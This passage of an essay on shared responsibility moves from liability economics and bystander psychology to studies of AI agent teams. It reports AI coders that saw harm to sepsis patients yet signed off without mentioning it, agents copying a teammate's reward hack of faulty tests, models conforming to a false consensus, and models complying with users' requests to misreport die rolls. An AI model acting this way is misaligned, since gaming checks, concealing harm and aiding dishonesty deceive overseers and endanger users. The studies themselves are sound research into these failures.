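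Critics also doubt that courts can get negligence standards right in practice. *Sharing Responsibility Instead of Allocating Blame* (Friedman, 2018) argues that when either a driver or a pedestrian could prevent an accident, negligence rules give both efficient incentives only under unrealistic conditions. Friedman would instead divide liability according to how much each person's actions raised the chance of the accident.

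Shared liability can also produce too much care. The legal scholar Guttel distinguishes precautions that replace one another from precautions that work better together. In the clinic case, the developer's test makes the supplier's checks unnecessary, so each party is tempted to rely on the others. Suppose instead that two companies can prevent a loss of 100 only if both take care, at a cost of 60 each. Accepting the loss would be cheaper than spending 120 to prevent it. But if each expects the other to be careful, each will spend 60 to avoid paying the whole 100 as the only careless one.

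Li and Schnedler (2024), *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, offer a different reason to put one party in charge. They describe a manager who sees only that a project failed and does not want to punish anyone who was not responsible. Any member could have taken charge and asked the others for help, so the manager cannot tell whose failure it was. She punishes nobody, and because the members expect this, none of them acts. Naming one member responsible solves the problem, but only if the manager can no longer blame the others. Holmström's bonus scheme instead punishes everyone whenever the team fails. It needs a manager who is willing to punish people who did nothing wrong, and many courts and employers are not.

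### Developers and deployers in one market

Two recent economic models apply this reasoning to AI companies that share revenue or pay each other fees. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) considers a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a deployer that adapts it for a particular use. The two companies first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then chooses how safe to make the AI model, and the deployer can make it safer. In the paper's simplest example, revenue equals the final level of safety, and raising safety by d costs d².

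Suppose they split revenue equally. Each gets only half of what an improvement earns, so each raises safety by 0.25, for a total of 0.5. They would both earn more if each added 0.5, which is Holmström's problem in a team of two. A regulator can require a minimum level of safety from the developer, from the deployer's finished product, or from both. The equations give these results for an equal split:

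| Minimum required | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Deployer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Deployer 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Deployer 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer 0.5, deployer 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The weak requirement of 0.49 makes the product slightly less safe than no requirement would. The developer knows that the deployer must reach 0.49 anyway, so it spends nothing on safety and leaves the deployer to do all the work for almost no profit. With an equal split, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety from 0.5 to the required minimum, so lower requirements in this range do more harm. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak requirement backfires whenever both companies receive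 part of the revenue. The range of harmful requirements widens as the developer's share grows.

Requirements on both companies raise safety to 1 and leave both better off. Promising each other to invest more would not achieve this, because once the developer had added its 0.5, the deployer would earn 0.25 by keeping its promise but 0.313 by adding only 0.25. The regulation makes both promises credible, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask to be regulated. Laufer and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated 49,686 versions of a game in which the companies also invest in performance. Requirements backfired when they were just below the unregulated level of safety and fell mainly on the deployer.

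The model leaves out injured third parties, so safety matters to the companies only because customers pay for it. It also assumes that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the minimum perfectly.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells access to its AI model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. Only the agencies lose money from accidents, but the developer still has a reason to make its AI model safer because the agencies will pay more for it. The developer's safety data helps all of them, while data that one agency collects helps only that agency. The paper does not find that weak regulation backfires.

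The developer may nevertheless invest too little, because each agency bargains over its own fee after the developer has paid for the safety work. With subscription fees and equal bargaining power, the developer receives only half of the value its work creates. The agencies might all be willing to pay for more, but they cannot do so together because each negotiates separately. By contrast, the agencies generally invest more than would maximize the industry's combined profit, because some of an agency's gain from a safer chatbot comes from taking its rivals' customers.

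The models seem to disagree about backfiring because they assume different costs. In the example from Laufer and colleagues, the deployer's costs rise steeply, so it normally adds the same 0.25 whatever the developer does. If the developer does less, the final product is less safe. Tsoy assumes that each extra piece of safety data costs the same, so an agency keeps collecting until it reaches its own target, making up for anything the developer left out. A required minimum below that target changes nothing, and a higher one makes the product safer, though a very strict one may lead companies not to use the model. Which assumption is more realistic probably depends on whether a deployer can fix a weak model by itself.

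Tsoy also considers making the developer pay for some of the accidents. If the law only moves part of the existing liability from the agencies to the developer, neither safety nor profits change. The developer raises its fees to cover the new cost, and the agencies can afford them because they now pay less for accidents. This result holds when fees are charged by usage and the contract also sets how much safety work each agency will do. Adding new liability usually increases investment in safety, unless the companies would bear much of the extra cost no matter how much they invested. The model covers frequent, minor errors, not catastrophes, and assumes that the competing companies are identical.

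Even under the Shapley division, a contract could give the developer in the clinic case a reason to run its test. If the developer ran it, the supplier and the clinic would together save 345 in damages, while the developer would be 25 worse off. The supplier and the clinic could pay the developer any amount between 25 and 345, and all three would gain. But they would have to know about the test, agree on who pays, and check that the developer had run it. That is hard for a supplier that does not know which products use its records.

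## How people act when others share the responsibility

In the clinic case, each party was careless because care cost more than its share of the damages. People also hold back when no money is at stake, because someone else could act instead. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and some teams of AI agents behave in a similar way. A developer might skip a test partly because it expects the clinic to notice a strange dose, while the clinician assumes that somebody tested the assistant.

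### The seizure experiment

Research on the subject grew out of the fatal stabbing of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. The *New York Times* reported that 38 neighbours had watched and none had called the police. Later researchers have questioned that account, but commentators at the time blamed the apathy of city life. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, suspected that the number of witnesses was itself the problem.

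In one experiment, students at New York University each sat alone in a small room and discussed the problems of college life over an intercom. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the students could not know what anyone else was doing. The other voices were recordings. One of them mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and when his turn came again he stammered, begged for help, choked and fell silent. Some students believed that they alone could hear him. Others believed that one other person, or four others, could hear him too.

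| Other listeners | Students tested | Reported before the voice cut out | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every student who believed nobody else was listening eventually went for help. Among those who believed four others could hear, 31% went for help before the simulated seizure ended, and 62% did so within the six minutes the experimenters allowed. The groups were small, so the 31% is only four people, but many later experiments have found the same pattern.

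The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they asked whether the victim was all right. Personality tests did not predict who would help. Students in the larger groups said they knew others were listening but that this had not affected them, so they apparently did not notice the influence the experiment detected. An organisation that relies on several reviewers would probably learn little by asking each of them whether the others make them less careful.

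### Other people's calm and fear of judgement

Darley and Latané suggested several reasons why people might be less likely to help when other witnesses are present. Everyone present shares the duty to act, so each person feels less pressure to help. The witnesses also share any blame for doing nothing. And someone who cannot see the other witnesses may assume that one of them has already called for help.

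People in groups may also hold back for reasons unrelated to sharing responsibility. They may look to others to judge whether there is an emergency. In another experiment by Latané and Darley, smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Three quarters of those who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did so when two actors beside them ignored it. People may also fear looking foolish in front of others if the alarm is false.

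People on the intercom could not see how the others reacted, so they could not have been misled by the others' calm. The intercom did less to rule out embarrassment. Schwartz and Gottlieb, in *Bystander reactions to a violent theft*, separated the explanations by exposing 72 male students in Israel to a violent crime during a staged discussion. They varied whether a student knew that the other witnesses were not reacting, and whether those witnesses could tell what he did. Some students believed that they were the only witness. Students who knew only that other witnesses existed helped less than these lone students, and this comparison isolates the effect of sharing responsibility.

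The distinction matters because the remedies differ. According to EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology*, Latané and Darley thought that a witness must notice an event, interpret it as an emergency, and then decide that it is his or her own responsibility to act before intervening. Other people's calm interferes with the interpretation, which better information can correct, but diffusion of responsibility can stop even a well-informed witness. When the clinic switched off its warning, the clinician lost information and could easily take the silence for safety. If the warning had instead appeared on five clinicians' screens, each might have understood it and left it to the others.

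### The volunteer's dilemma

Holding back can also be a rational choice. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which each of n people can act, lowering their own payoff by c. If at least one person acts, everyone receives a benefit b, including those who did nothing. If nobody acts, nobody receives anything. Free-riding in teams normally makes everyone work slightly too little, but the danger in this game is that nobody does the one thing needed.

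Suppose the members cannot coordinate, and each does nothing with probability q. Someone who acts gets b − c for certain. Someone who does nothing gets b unless all the others also do nothing, which happens with probability qⁿ⁻¹. In an equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, both choices must be equally good, since otherwise everyone would switch to the better one:

b − c = b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹), so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

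The chance that all n people do nothing is qⁿ, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If acting costs a fifth of what each person gains from it, the results are:

| People who could act | Chance that each acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 2% | 20% |

Adding people therefore makes failure more likely. It also benefits no one, because each person's average gain stays at b − c, the same as from always acting. Diekmann (1993) notes that the game has other equilibria, in which one particular person acts and the rest do nothing. The volunteer still gets b − c and everyone else gets the full b, so no one does worse than when the group leaves it to chance. But a group can seldom reach such an equilibrium without some way of choosing the volunteer.

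Experiments support only half of this theory. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted. Contrary to the theory, though, larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer. A little randomness in people's choices is enough to explain this. If each of 100 people acted 5% of the time, whatever the others were likely to do, the chance that at least one acted would be over 99%. *Let George Do It* also points out that many large social groups have overcome free-rider problems.

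### The victim's chance of getting help

Darley and Latané saw that a victim cares whether anyone helps, not how likely each witness is to help. Their figures imply that, if listeners decide independently, the chance of someone reporting the seizure before the voice cut out was 85% with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five, so the extra listeners almost exactly offset each person's greater reluctance in a group.

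Students were slower to go for help when they believed that others were listening. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone students had gone for help, but none of those who believed that four others were listening had done so. Even if somebody eventually reports every fault in an AI product, slow reports can allow many more people to be hurt.

Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined studies from the 1960s to 2010 and confirmed that people are less likely to help when others are present. The average effect was modest, about a third of a standard deviation, and it was weaker in dangerous emergencies. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, reported in *The Psychologist*, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those sitting with another person. When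 he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%.

One explanation is that obvious danger is hard to mistake for something harmless. In the volunteer's dilemma, danger to the victim also increases the benefit of helping. But it makes helping riskier too, since a large attacker can injure the helper, so the theory alone does not predict that danger will weaken the bystander effect.

Footage of real fights seems at first to contradict this research. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them. The rate did not differ significantly between the cities, and each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would help by about 10%.

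A victim can be likely to get help from somebody even if each bystander is less likely to help when others are present. In one study, an average of 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, yet nine in ten victims got help. The study did not test whether the same people would have been more willing to help if they had been alone.

Its rate of help may also be too high. Philpot and colleagues counted calming gestures and consoling the victim as interventions, as well as pulling the fighters apart. All the footage came from city-centre areas with many bars, where some bystanders had probably been drinking. But the videos had no sound, so the researchers missed anyone who only shouted. Earlier estimates from police files ranged from 11% to 74%, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the method of observation.

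People in a street crowd can watch the fight and see whether anyone has stepped in. The companies behind an AI product are few and often cannot see one another's work, so they are more like the students on the intercom. If three companies each leave a check to the others, they lack the numbers that make it more likely someone in a crowd will act.

### Asking one person to act

If responsibility weakens when many people share it, giving it to one of them should make that person more likely to act. Moriarty tested this by staging thefts in New York (*Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander*, 1975). At Jones Beach, a researcher left a portable radio on a blanket, and an accomplice later took it. About 20% of the people nearby tried to stop the thief, compared with about 95% of those who had agreed to watch the blanket when the researcher asked. Moriarty found the same tendency in cafeterias,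 where the thief took a suitcase.

People who had agreed to watch were more likely to notice the theft and, if they noticed it, more likely to act. So the request changed what people paid attention to as well as what they felt obliged to do. In a preliminary test for *Sex Differences in Bystander Intervention in a Theft*, Austin (1979) found that only people who had made a promise intervened, although in the main studies the amount of harm to the victim also mattered.

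This is strong evidence that a small, specific request can change behaviour, at least over a few minutes on a beach. The person could see the radio, knew exactly what to look for, and had made a promise to someone they had just met. Such promises may have less effect on an employee who signs off on a hundred AI outputs a day. A person also has to be able to do something about the problem. Percy and d'Avila Garcez imagine a therapist on call for several AI systems, who has a clear assignment but very little control.

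Feeling personally involved in a matter may work like a promise. Chekroun and Brauer (2002), in *The bystander effect and social control behavior*, based three field studies on the idea that the presence of others discourages people from rebuking a rule-breaker only when they feel little personal involvement.

### Shifting the blame to a delegate

Responsibility can weaken when people cause harm as well as when they fail to prevent it as bystanders. For example, a person can have someone else make the harmful decision. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested how much blame a person can avoid by doing this.

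Their experiment put students in Zurich into groups of four, with a decider, a delegate and two receivers. The decider could split 20 points fairly, with 5 for each person, or unfairly, with 9 each for the decider and the delegate and 1 for each receiver. The decider could also let the delegate choose. One receiver could then give up a point to punish the others by taking away as many as seven of their points. Each point was worth three Swiss francs.

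In another version of the experiment, the decider could leave the choice to a die, which gave the unfair split 40% of the time. The table shows the average number of points that receivers took away after an unfair split.

| Version | Who chose the unfair split | Taken from the decider | Taken from the delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate available | Decider | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Delegate available | Delegate | 1.31 | 3.96 |
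| Die available | Decider | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| Die available | Die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Deciders who passed the decision to another person avoided more than two thirds of the punishment, and they learned to take advantage of this. Only 17% delegated when the receivers could not punish anyone, compared with 56% when the receivers could. Delegating earned the most, at 5.93 points on average, compared with 4.80 for splitting fairly and 4.73 for splitting unfairly.

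When the game ran for ten rounds, receivers did not become harsher towards deciders who delegated. Deciders delegated in 53% of cases during the first five rounds and 66% during the last five. Receivers still punished the delegate more than the decider in a version where the decider could get the unfair split only by delegating.

The die is a closer comparison to a machine, because nobody can punish it. Deciders who used it avoided about a third of the punishment, even though no other person was there to take the blame. But people may think an AI system has made a judgement, unlike a die, so the experiment does not show how much blame they would shift to an AI system.

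In this experiment, delegation mainly changed who was punished for unfair outcomes and did not make them more common. When punishment was possible, 39% of groups ended up with an unfair split if the decider could delegate, and 38% if they could not. But outcomes can get worse when people choose their delegates. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) had participants pick an agent to share money on their behalf, and they tended to pick the agents who gave away the least.

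### When one person's choice seems not to matter

People may also feel less responsible because they expect the harm to happen anyway. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide Enron's losses, later said that if he had refused, the company would have found another finance chief, but that this did not excuse him. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) tested the same reasoning in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, where a person is pivotal if the outcome depends on their choice.

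In one study's main experiment, 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, chose between saving a mouse and receiving €10 for having it killed. Some chose alone, while others were in groups of eight that had eight mice between them, and if even one member took the money, all eight mice died. Of those who chose alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. The mice were healthy animals that laboratories had bred but could not use and would otherwise have killed. Participants learned this only afterwards.

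Falk and colleagues explain the difference with a simple rule. Let p be a member's estimate of the chance that the other seven will all refuse the money, and let m be how much the eight deaths would trouble that member, measured in units of what €10 is worth to him or her. Taking the money gains 1 for certain but changes the fate of the mice only with probability p. Someone who cares only about consequences therefore takes it whenever

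p × m ≤ 1

A member who sees a 10% chance of being pivotal will take the money unless preventing the deaths is worth more than about €100 to them. Consistent with this rule, participants took the money more often when they thought they were less likely to be pivotal. But about 18% of those who were certain their choice would not matter still refused, which suggests that some people follow a moral rule regardless of the consequences.

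A second experiment replaced the mice with donations to a charity for children with cancer. Among people choosing alone, 39.7% kept €10 instead of giving the charity €15, compared with 58.3% in groups of eight, where one selfish member destroyed the whole group's donation. When participants unexpectedly had to choose again, selfish choices rose by 12.5 percentage points in groups but hardly changed among people choosing alone. Group members had greatly overestimated the chance that their own choice would decide the outcome in the first round, and learning what had happened led them to lower their estimates. In another version, members chose one after another, and once somebody had destroyed the donation, almost everyone who chose later took the money.

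All the mice in the groups died, but the change in people's behaviour explains very little of this. Even if each member had refused as often as people did alone, the chance that all eight would refuse was only about 0.7%. Nearly all the harm came from the rule that one selfish choice was enough to cause it. Extra people made harm more likely under this rule, whereas on the street they made help more likely because one helper was enough. In an AI supply chain, adding companies can make the product safer if any one company's check can catch an error, even if each company is a little less careful. It makes the product more dangerous if one careless company can cause the injury alone.

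### Asking a machine to cheat

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied delegation to AI, which has no income or reputation to lose. Participants watched ten private die rolls and received one US cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a computer program in one of three ways.

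| How the participant reported | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A person who writes a rule such as "report a six when the die shows two" has to state the lie, while a person who turns a dial towards profit can benefit from cheating without describing it. A second study with 801 people gave almost the same results, even though participants could choose whether to delegate.

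The 15% honesty rate probably exaggerates the effect of the dial, because only the setting at the accuracy end, one of seven, counted as honest. A participant who moved the dial a single notch from there counted as a partial cheat. But the main results also held when Köbis and colleagues measured how much the reported rolls differed from the true ones. The 75% honesty rate is harder to explain, because participants in that group had to spell out any lie just as plainly as if they had told it themselves. Köbis and colleagues had not expected so large a drop.

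The effect seems to come from the vague instructions rather than the machine itself. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents. About a quarter said they had asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that participants asked for more of it from machines than from people.

When participants told human agents to cheat as much as possible, about half of the agents refused and reported honestly, although they would have earned more by complying. Köbis and colleagues gave the same kind of instruction to four language models. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 79%. Replacing a human agent with a model therefore largely removed a check that had stopped about half of the worst requests. These models are several generations old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

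Delegating to a machine does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that, in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss, people behaved more prosocially when they delegated. It also cites earlier research in which people cheated about three times as much with a machine as with a person. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that participants were about as generous whether the other person had chosen to let a language model decide or the model had taken over at random. Those games did not offer a private profit from lying, which may be why the results differ.

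Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity was less effective than a ban on misreporting die rolls, and the ban worked best when placed at the end of the user's message. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, responded most readily to all the warnings. Such a specific ban is hard to use widely because the deployer has to foresee how users might want to cheat and write a separate prohibition for each task.

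## How teams of AI agents act when responsibility is shared

A company can give a job to a team of AI agents instead of a single agent. Typically, a manager agent divides the work and each of the others completes a part. Any of them might leave a danger for someone else to deal with, as the students on the intercom did. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested this by giving the same tasks to a single agent and to a team running on the same model.

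### One manager and eight coders

The team's project manager split the job into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders. The coders shared a folder but could not message one another. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating only the 27 needed to reach 95% would bring the average cost to $1,445. The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program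 caught.

The other software task involved a program that recommends 50 of 90 news articles. It was supposed to attract 5 million views while keeping misinformation to 5% of the list, but the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Here the safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

The table shows how many percentage points lower the team's average safety score was than the single agent's.

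| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A company therefore can't predict a team's behavior by testing one agent or by testing the team on a different task.

A lower safety score does not always reflect a mistake, since a program that treated everybody would catch every case at enormous cost. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's compromise as their standard because that agent could see the whole problem. The comparison is sensible, but that compromise was not necessarily the right one.

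### Testing, noticing and fixing

To find out why teams did worse, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts of every run and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, whether any had seen it miss patients, and whether any had then tried to fix the problem. Claude also noted agents who said somebody else should fix it or argued that it needed no fixing. It had to support every "yes" with a quotation from the transcript. Some agents saw the harm but signed off on the work without mentioning it.

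Teams running on Mythos Preview tested the sepsis program less often than the single agent, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to act when they noticed it. Srinivasan and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the single agent's advantage came from these behaviours. They first estimated how much higher each arrangement scored than the ordinary team, on a scale from 0 to 1, after allowing for differences between models. They then repeated the estimate while also holding testing, noticing and fixing constant, one after another. If the single agent did better only because it did these things more often, its advantage should disappear.

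| Arrangement | Advantage over ordinary team | Holding testing constant | Also noticing | Also fixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.241 | 0.184 | 0.168 | 0.039 |
| Team with group chat | 0.125 | 0.104 | 0.099 | 0.032 |
| Team with safety lead | 0.264 | 0.197 | 0.182 | 0.064 |
| Team with safety document | 0.152 | 0.153 | 0.154 | 0.144 |
| Team with lead and document | 0.318 | 0.255 | 0.242 | 0.120 |

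The single agent's advantage shrank by 84%, and the remaining difference of 0.039 could be due to chance. Nearly two thirds of the reduction came from controlling for attempted fixes. This is partly expected, because an agent that tries to catch more cases will usually catch more. The analysis is therefore more useful for locating where teams fail than for explaining why the coders did not try.

Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the arrangements at random, so the arrangements caused the differences in total score. But they only observed the testing and fixing, so something else about a run could have affected both these behaviours and the score. The model that read the transcripts also had each run's final result beforehand, which may have influenced its judgements despite the rule about quotations.

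On the news task, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the single agent's advantage, and that could be due to chance. Agents in ordinary teams noticed the misinformation problem in about 7% of runs, compared with 27% for the missed sepsis patients. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation of the sepsis results but a weak one of the news results.

### Which remedies worked

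The most successful single change was making one agent responsible for the whole. The manager named one of the eight coders as safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this raised the Mythos Preview team's score by 79 points, putting it above the single agent's. But it did not improve Opus 4.1's score on that task, and across all five models it hardly helped on the news task.

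The safety lead worked best when the manager also wrote a document setting out what the system had to do to be safe. With both, every model's team reached about the single agent's level on the sepsis task. On the news task, every team came within a few points of the single agent except Opus 4.6's, which remained 8 points behind. The document probably made each coder more cautious about its own module. As the table shows, it did not work by making agents test or fix more.

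Srinivasan and colleagues found that review by dedicated reviewers, fellow coders, or the manager did not reliably close the gap, nor did telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. On the sepsis task, a group chat helped Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 but not Opus 4.6. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety was also unreliable. The safety lead's success resembles the result of Moriarty's staged thefts, in which a bystander who had been asked to keep watch was much more likely to intervene.

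The researchers also tested the idea on consulting proposals. Teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent, but adding an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command made the teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's. All the models were Anthropic's, so it isn't known whether a safety lead would help teams built on other companies' models.

### Why reviewers approve bad work

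The news and sepsis tasks came from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). It found that teams of Opus 4.1 agents met business goals better than single agents but behaved less ethically. Its ten consulting tasks drew on real enforcement cases, such as a bank that had increased its profits through discriminatory lending. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for the single agent's. Single agents refused more often, but refusals explained only about 22% of the gap between single agents and teams in the main experiment.

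The transcripts help explain why review fails. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced ranking method, but it approved the strategy without comment. Reviewers often just ran the existing tests. In the consulting teams, agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections tended not to consider ethics. When other agents raised concerns, their colleagues ignored them and later stopped emailing them.

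The same study suggests another reason for the gap on the news task. In 30 of 50 runs, a single agent combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while teams mostly relied on a language model alone. A team could therefore do worse because of a design choice it made before there was any harmful result to notice, and the mediation analysis would miss this.

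The gap also depends on the model. With Opus 4.5, it nearly vanished on the consulting and sepsis tasks but remained on the news task. The newer Opus 4.6 and 4.7 showed large gaps on the sepsis task, although the two studies organized their teams differently. Shen and colleagues found little difference between teams and single agents for OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini often failed to follow the instructions for working in a team.

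### Agreeing with others and copying them

Agents can do worse in groups for reasons other than diffusion of responsibility. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) gave three models a puzzle in which they had to follow a chain of three facts to find an identification code. Every prompt also contained a wrong code. Some prompts included a false statement that other AI models would check the answer. When there were two or more of these imaginary checkers, the prompt also stated that they had all agreed on the wrong code.

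Mentioning one checker with no opinion changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points in eight of nine comparisons. Two checkers who agreed on the wrong code had a much larger effect. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 23% on one set of puzzles and from 100% to 43% on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did worse, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected. Accuracy usually recovered somewhat when there were more than two checkers, whereas diffusion of responsibility would be expected to lower it further. The results look more like conformity than a bystander effect, despite the paper's title. GPT-5.4 often cited the right evidence in its written reasoning before giving the wrong answer.

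Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

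Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission. When the record also showed that an audit had later reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the code cheated, perhaps because it showed them how.

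The agents broke a rule because they had seen another agent break it, not because of diffusion of responsibility. Team size had little effect on cheating. When the record was empty, none of 155 agents in teams of seven cheated, and only two of 159 did in teams of 256.

A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came before the system had accepted the cheat, with only 20% of agents going on to cheat. When the same warning came after acceptance, 82% cheated. Agents' responses also vary by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has passed tests that the agents can't see.

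### Finding the agent that caused a failure

When a team of agents fails, its owner may want to know which agent to correct. Researchers call this problem failure attribution. They usually try to find the decisive step, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the whole task succeed, and blame the agent that made it. This resembles the but-for test, but it blames one agent instead of dividing responsibility among several.

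*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that had to count the films that two top-ten lists had in common. One agent found the correct lists, but a second overlooked *Demon Slayer* when it compared them, so the team answered five instead of six. The wrong answer came at step 19, but the decisive error was the comparison at step 16. DeFA uses a language model to map which steps relied on which earlier ones, then traces the error back to its source.

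Finding where an error began is harder in long runs. One collection used in *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) averages 156 steps per run. The agents' work is interleaved, and they may repeat or reword a mistake many times, so an error is often easiest to see somewhere other than where it began.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that an early method for finding the cause of a failed run identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2% of the time. The table gives newer results with the language model GLM-5.2. Who&When contains 184 failed runs with the faulty step marked. In Who&When Pro, researchers inserted an error at a known step.

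| Method | Who&When: agent | Who&When: step | Pro: agent | Pro: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the whole record once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The higher scores on Who&When Pro are probably inflated. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that inserted errors can contain clues that make them easy to detect. In one part of the benchmark, a simple classifier that looked at each step separately found the faulty one in all 311 runs. On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones. On a third, blaming every agent scored about as well as GPT-4.1 on a measure that gives partial credit.

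Many failures have no decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied 596 failures by customer service agents and found an action that made success impossible in only 66 of them (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have finished. Such failures are usually labeled at the point where the agent stopped, so a rule that always blames the last step matches the label 67% to 96% of the time on their data, even though it ignores what the agent did.

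The sepsis teams raise a similar difficulty. If nobody tested the finished program, no single step is the mistake, because any of nine agents could have tested it. The next section covers a theorem by Naumov and Tao about outcomes that several agents could each have prevented.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a transcript also cannot prove what caused a failure. They recommend restoring the system to an earlier moment, changing one thing and letting the agents continue. But in one of their tests, restored copies behaved differently from the original run in up to 20 of 24 cases because the saved state left out the random number generator's position.

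*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used this approach on single agents doing office work. A model examined a failed run and replaced one action, and the original agent then carried on. The best model raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points more than repeating the original action did. For 5 of the 62 failures, no model found a repair. A successful repair doesn't always identify the original mistake, since replacing a later action may also undo it. But an owner who mainly wants the system to work may care more about the repair than the blame. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that people keep control of decisions about blame that have consequences, which is sensible given current accuracy.

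### Obedience or neglect?

A coder that did only its assigned module arguably did exactly what it was told. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that this can be sensible, because agents that take on work nobody gave them can also cause harm. Eight coders who each rewrote the others' modules whenever they disagreed would be hard to supervise. The safety lead had explicit permission to change any file when it got the good results, so those results do not show that agents should make such changes without permission.

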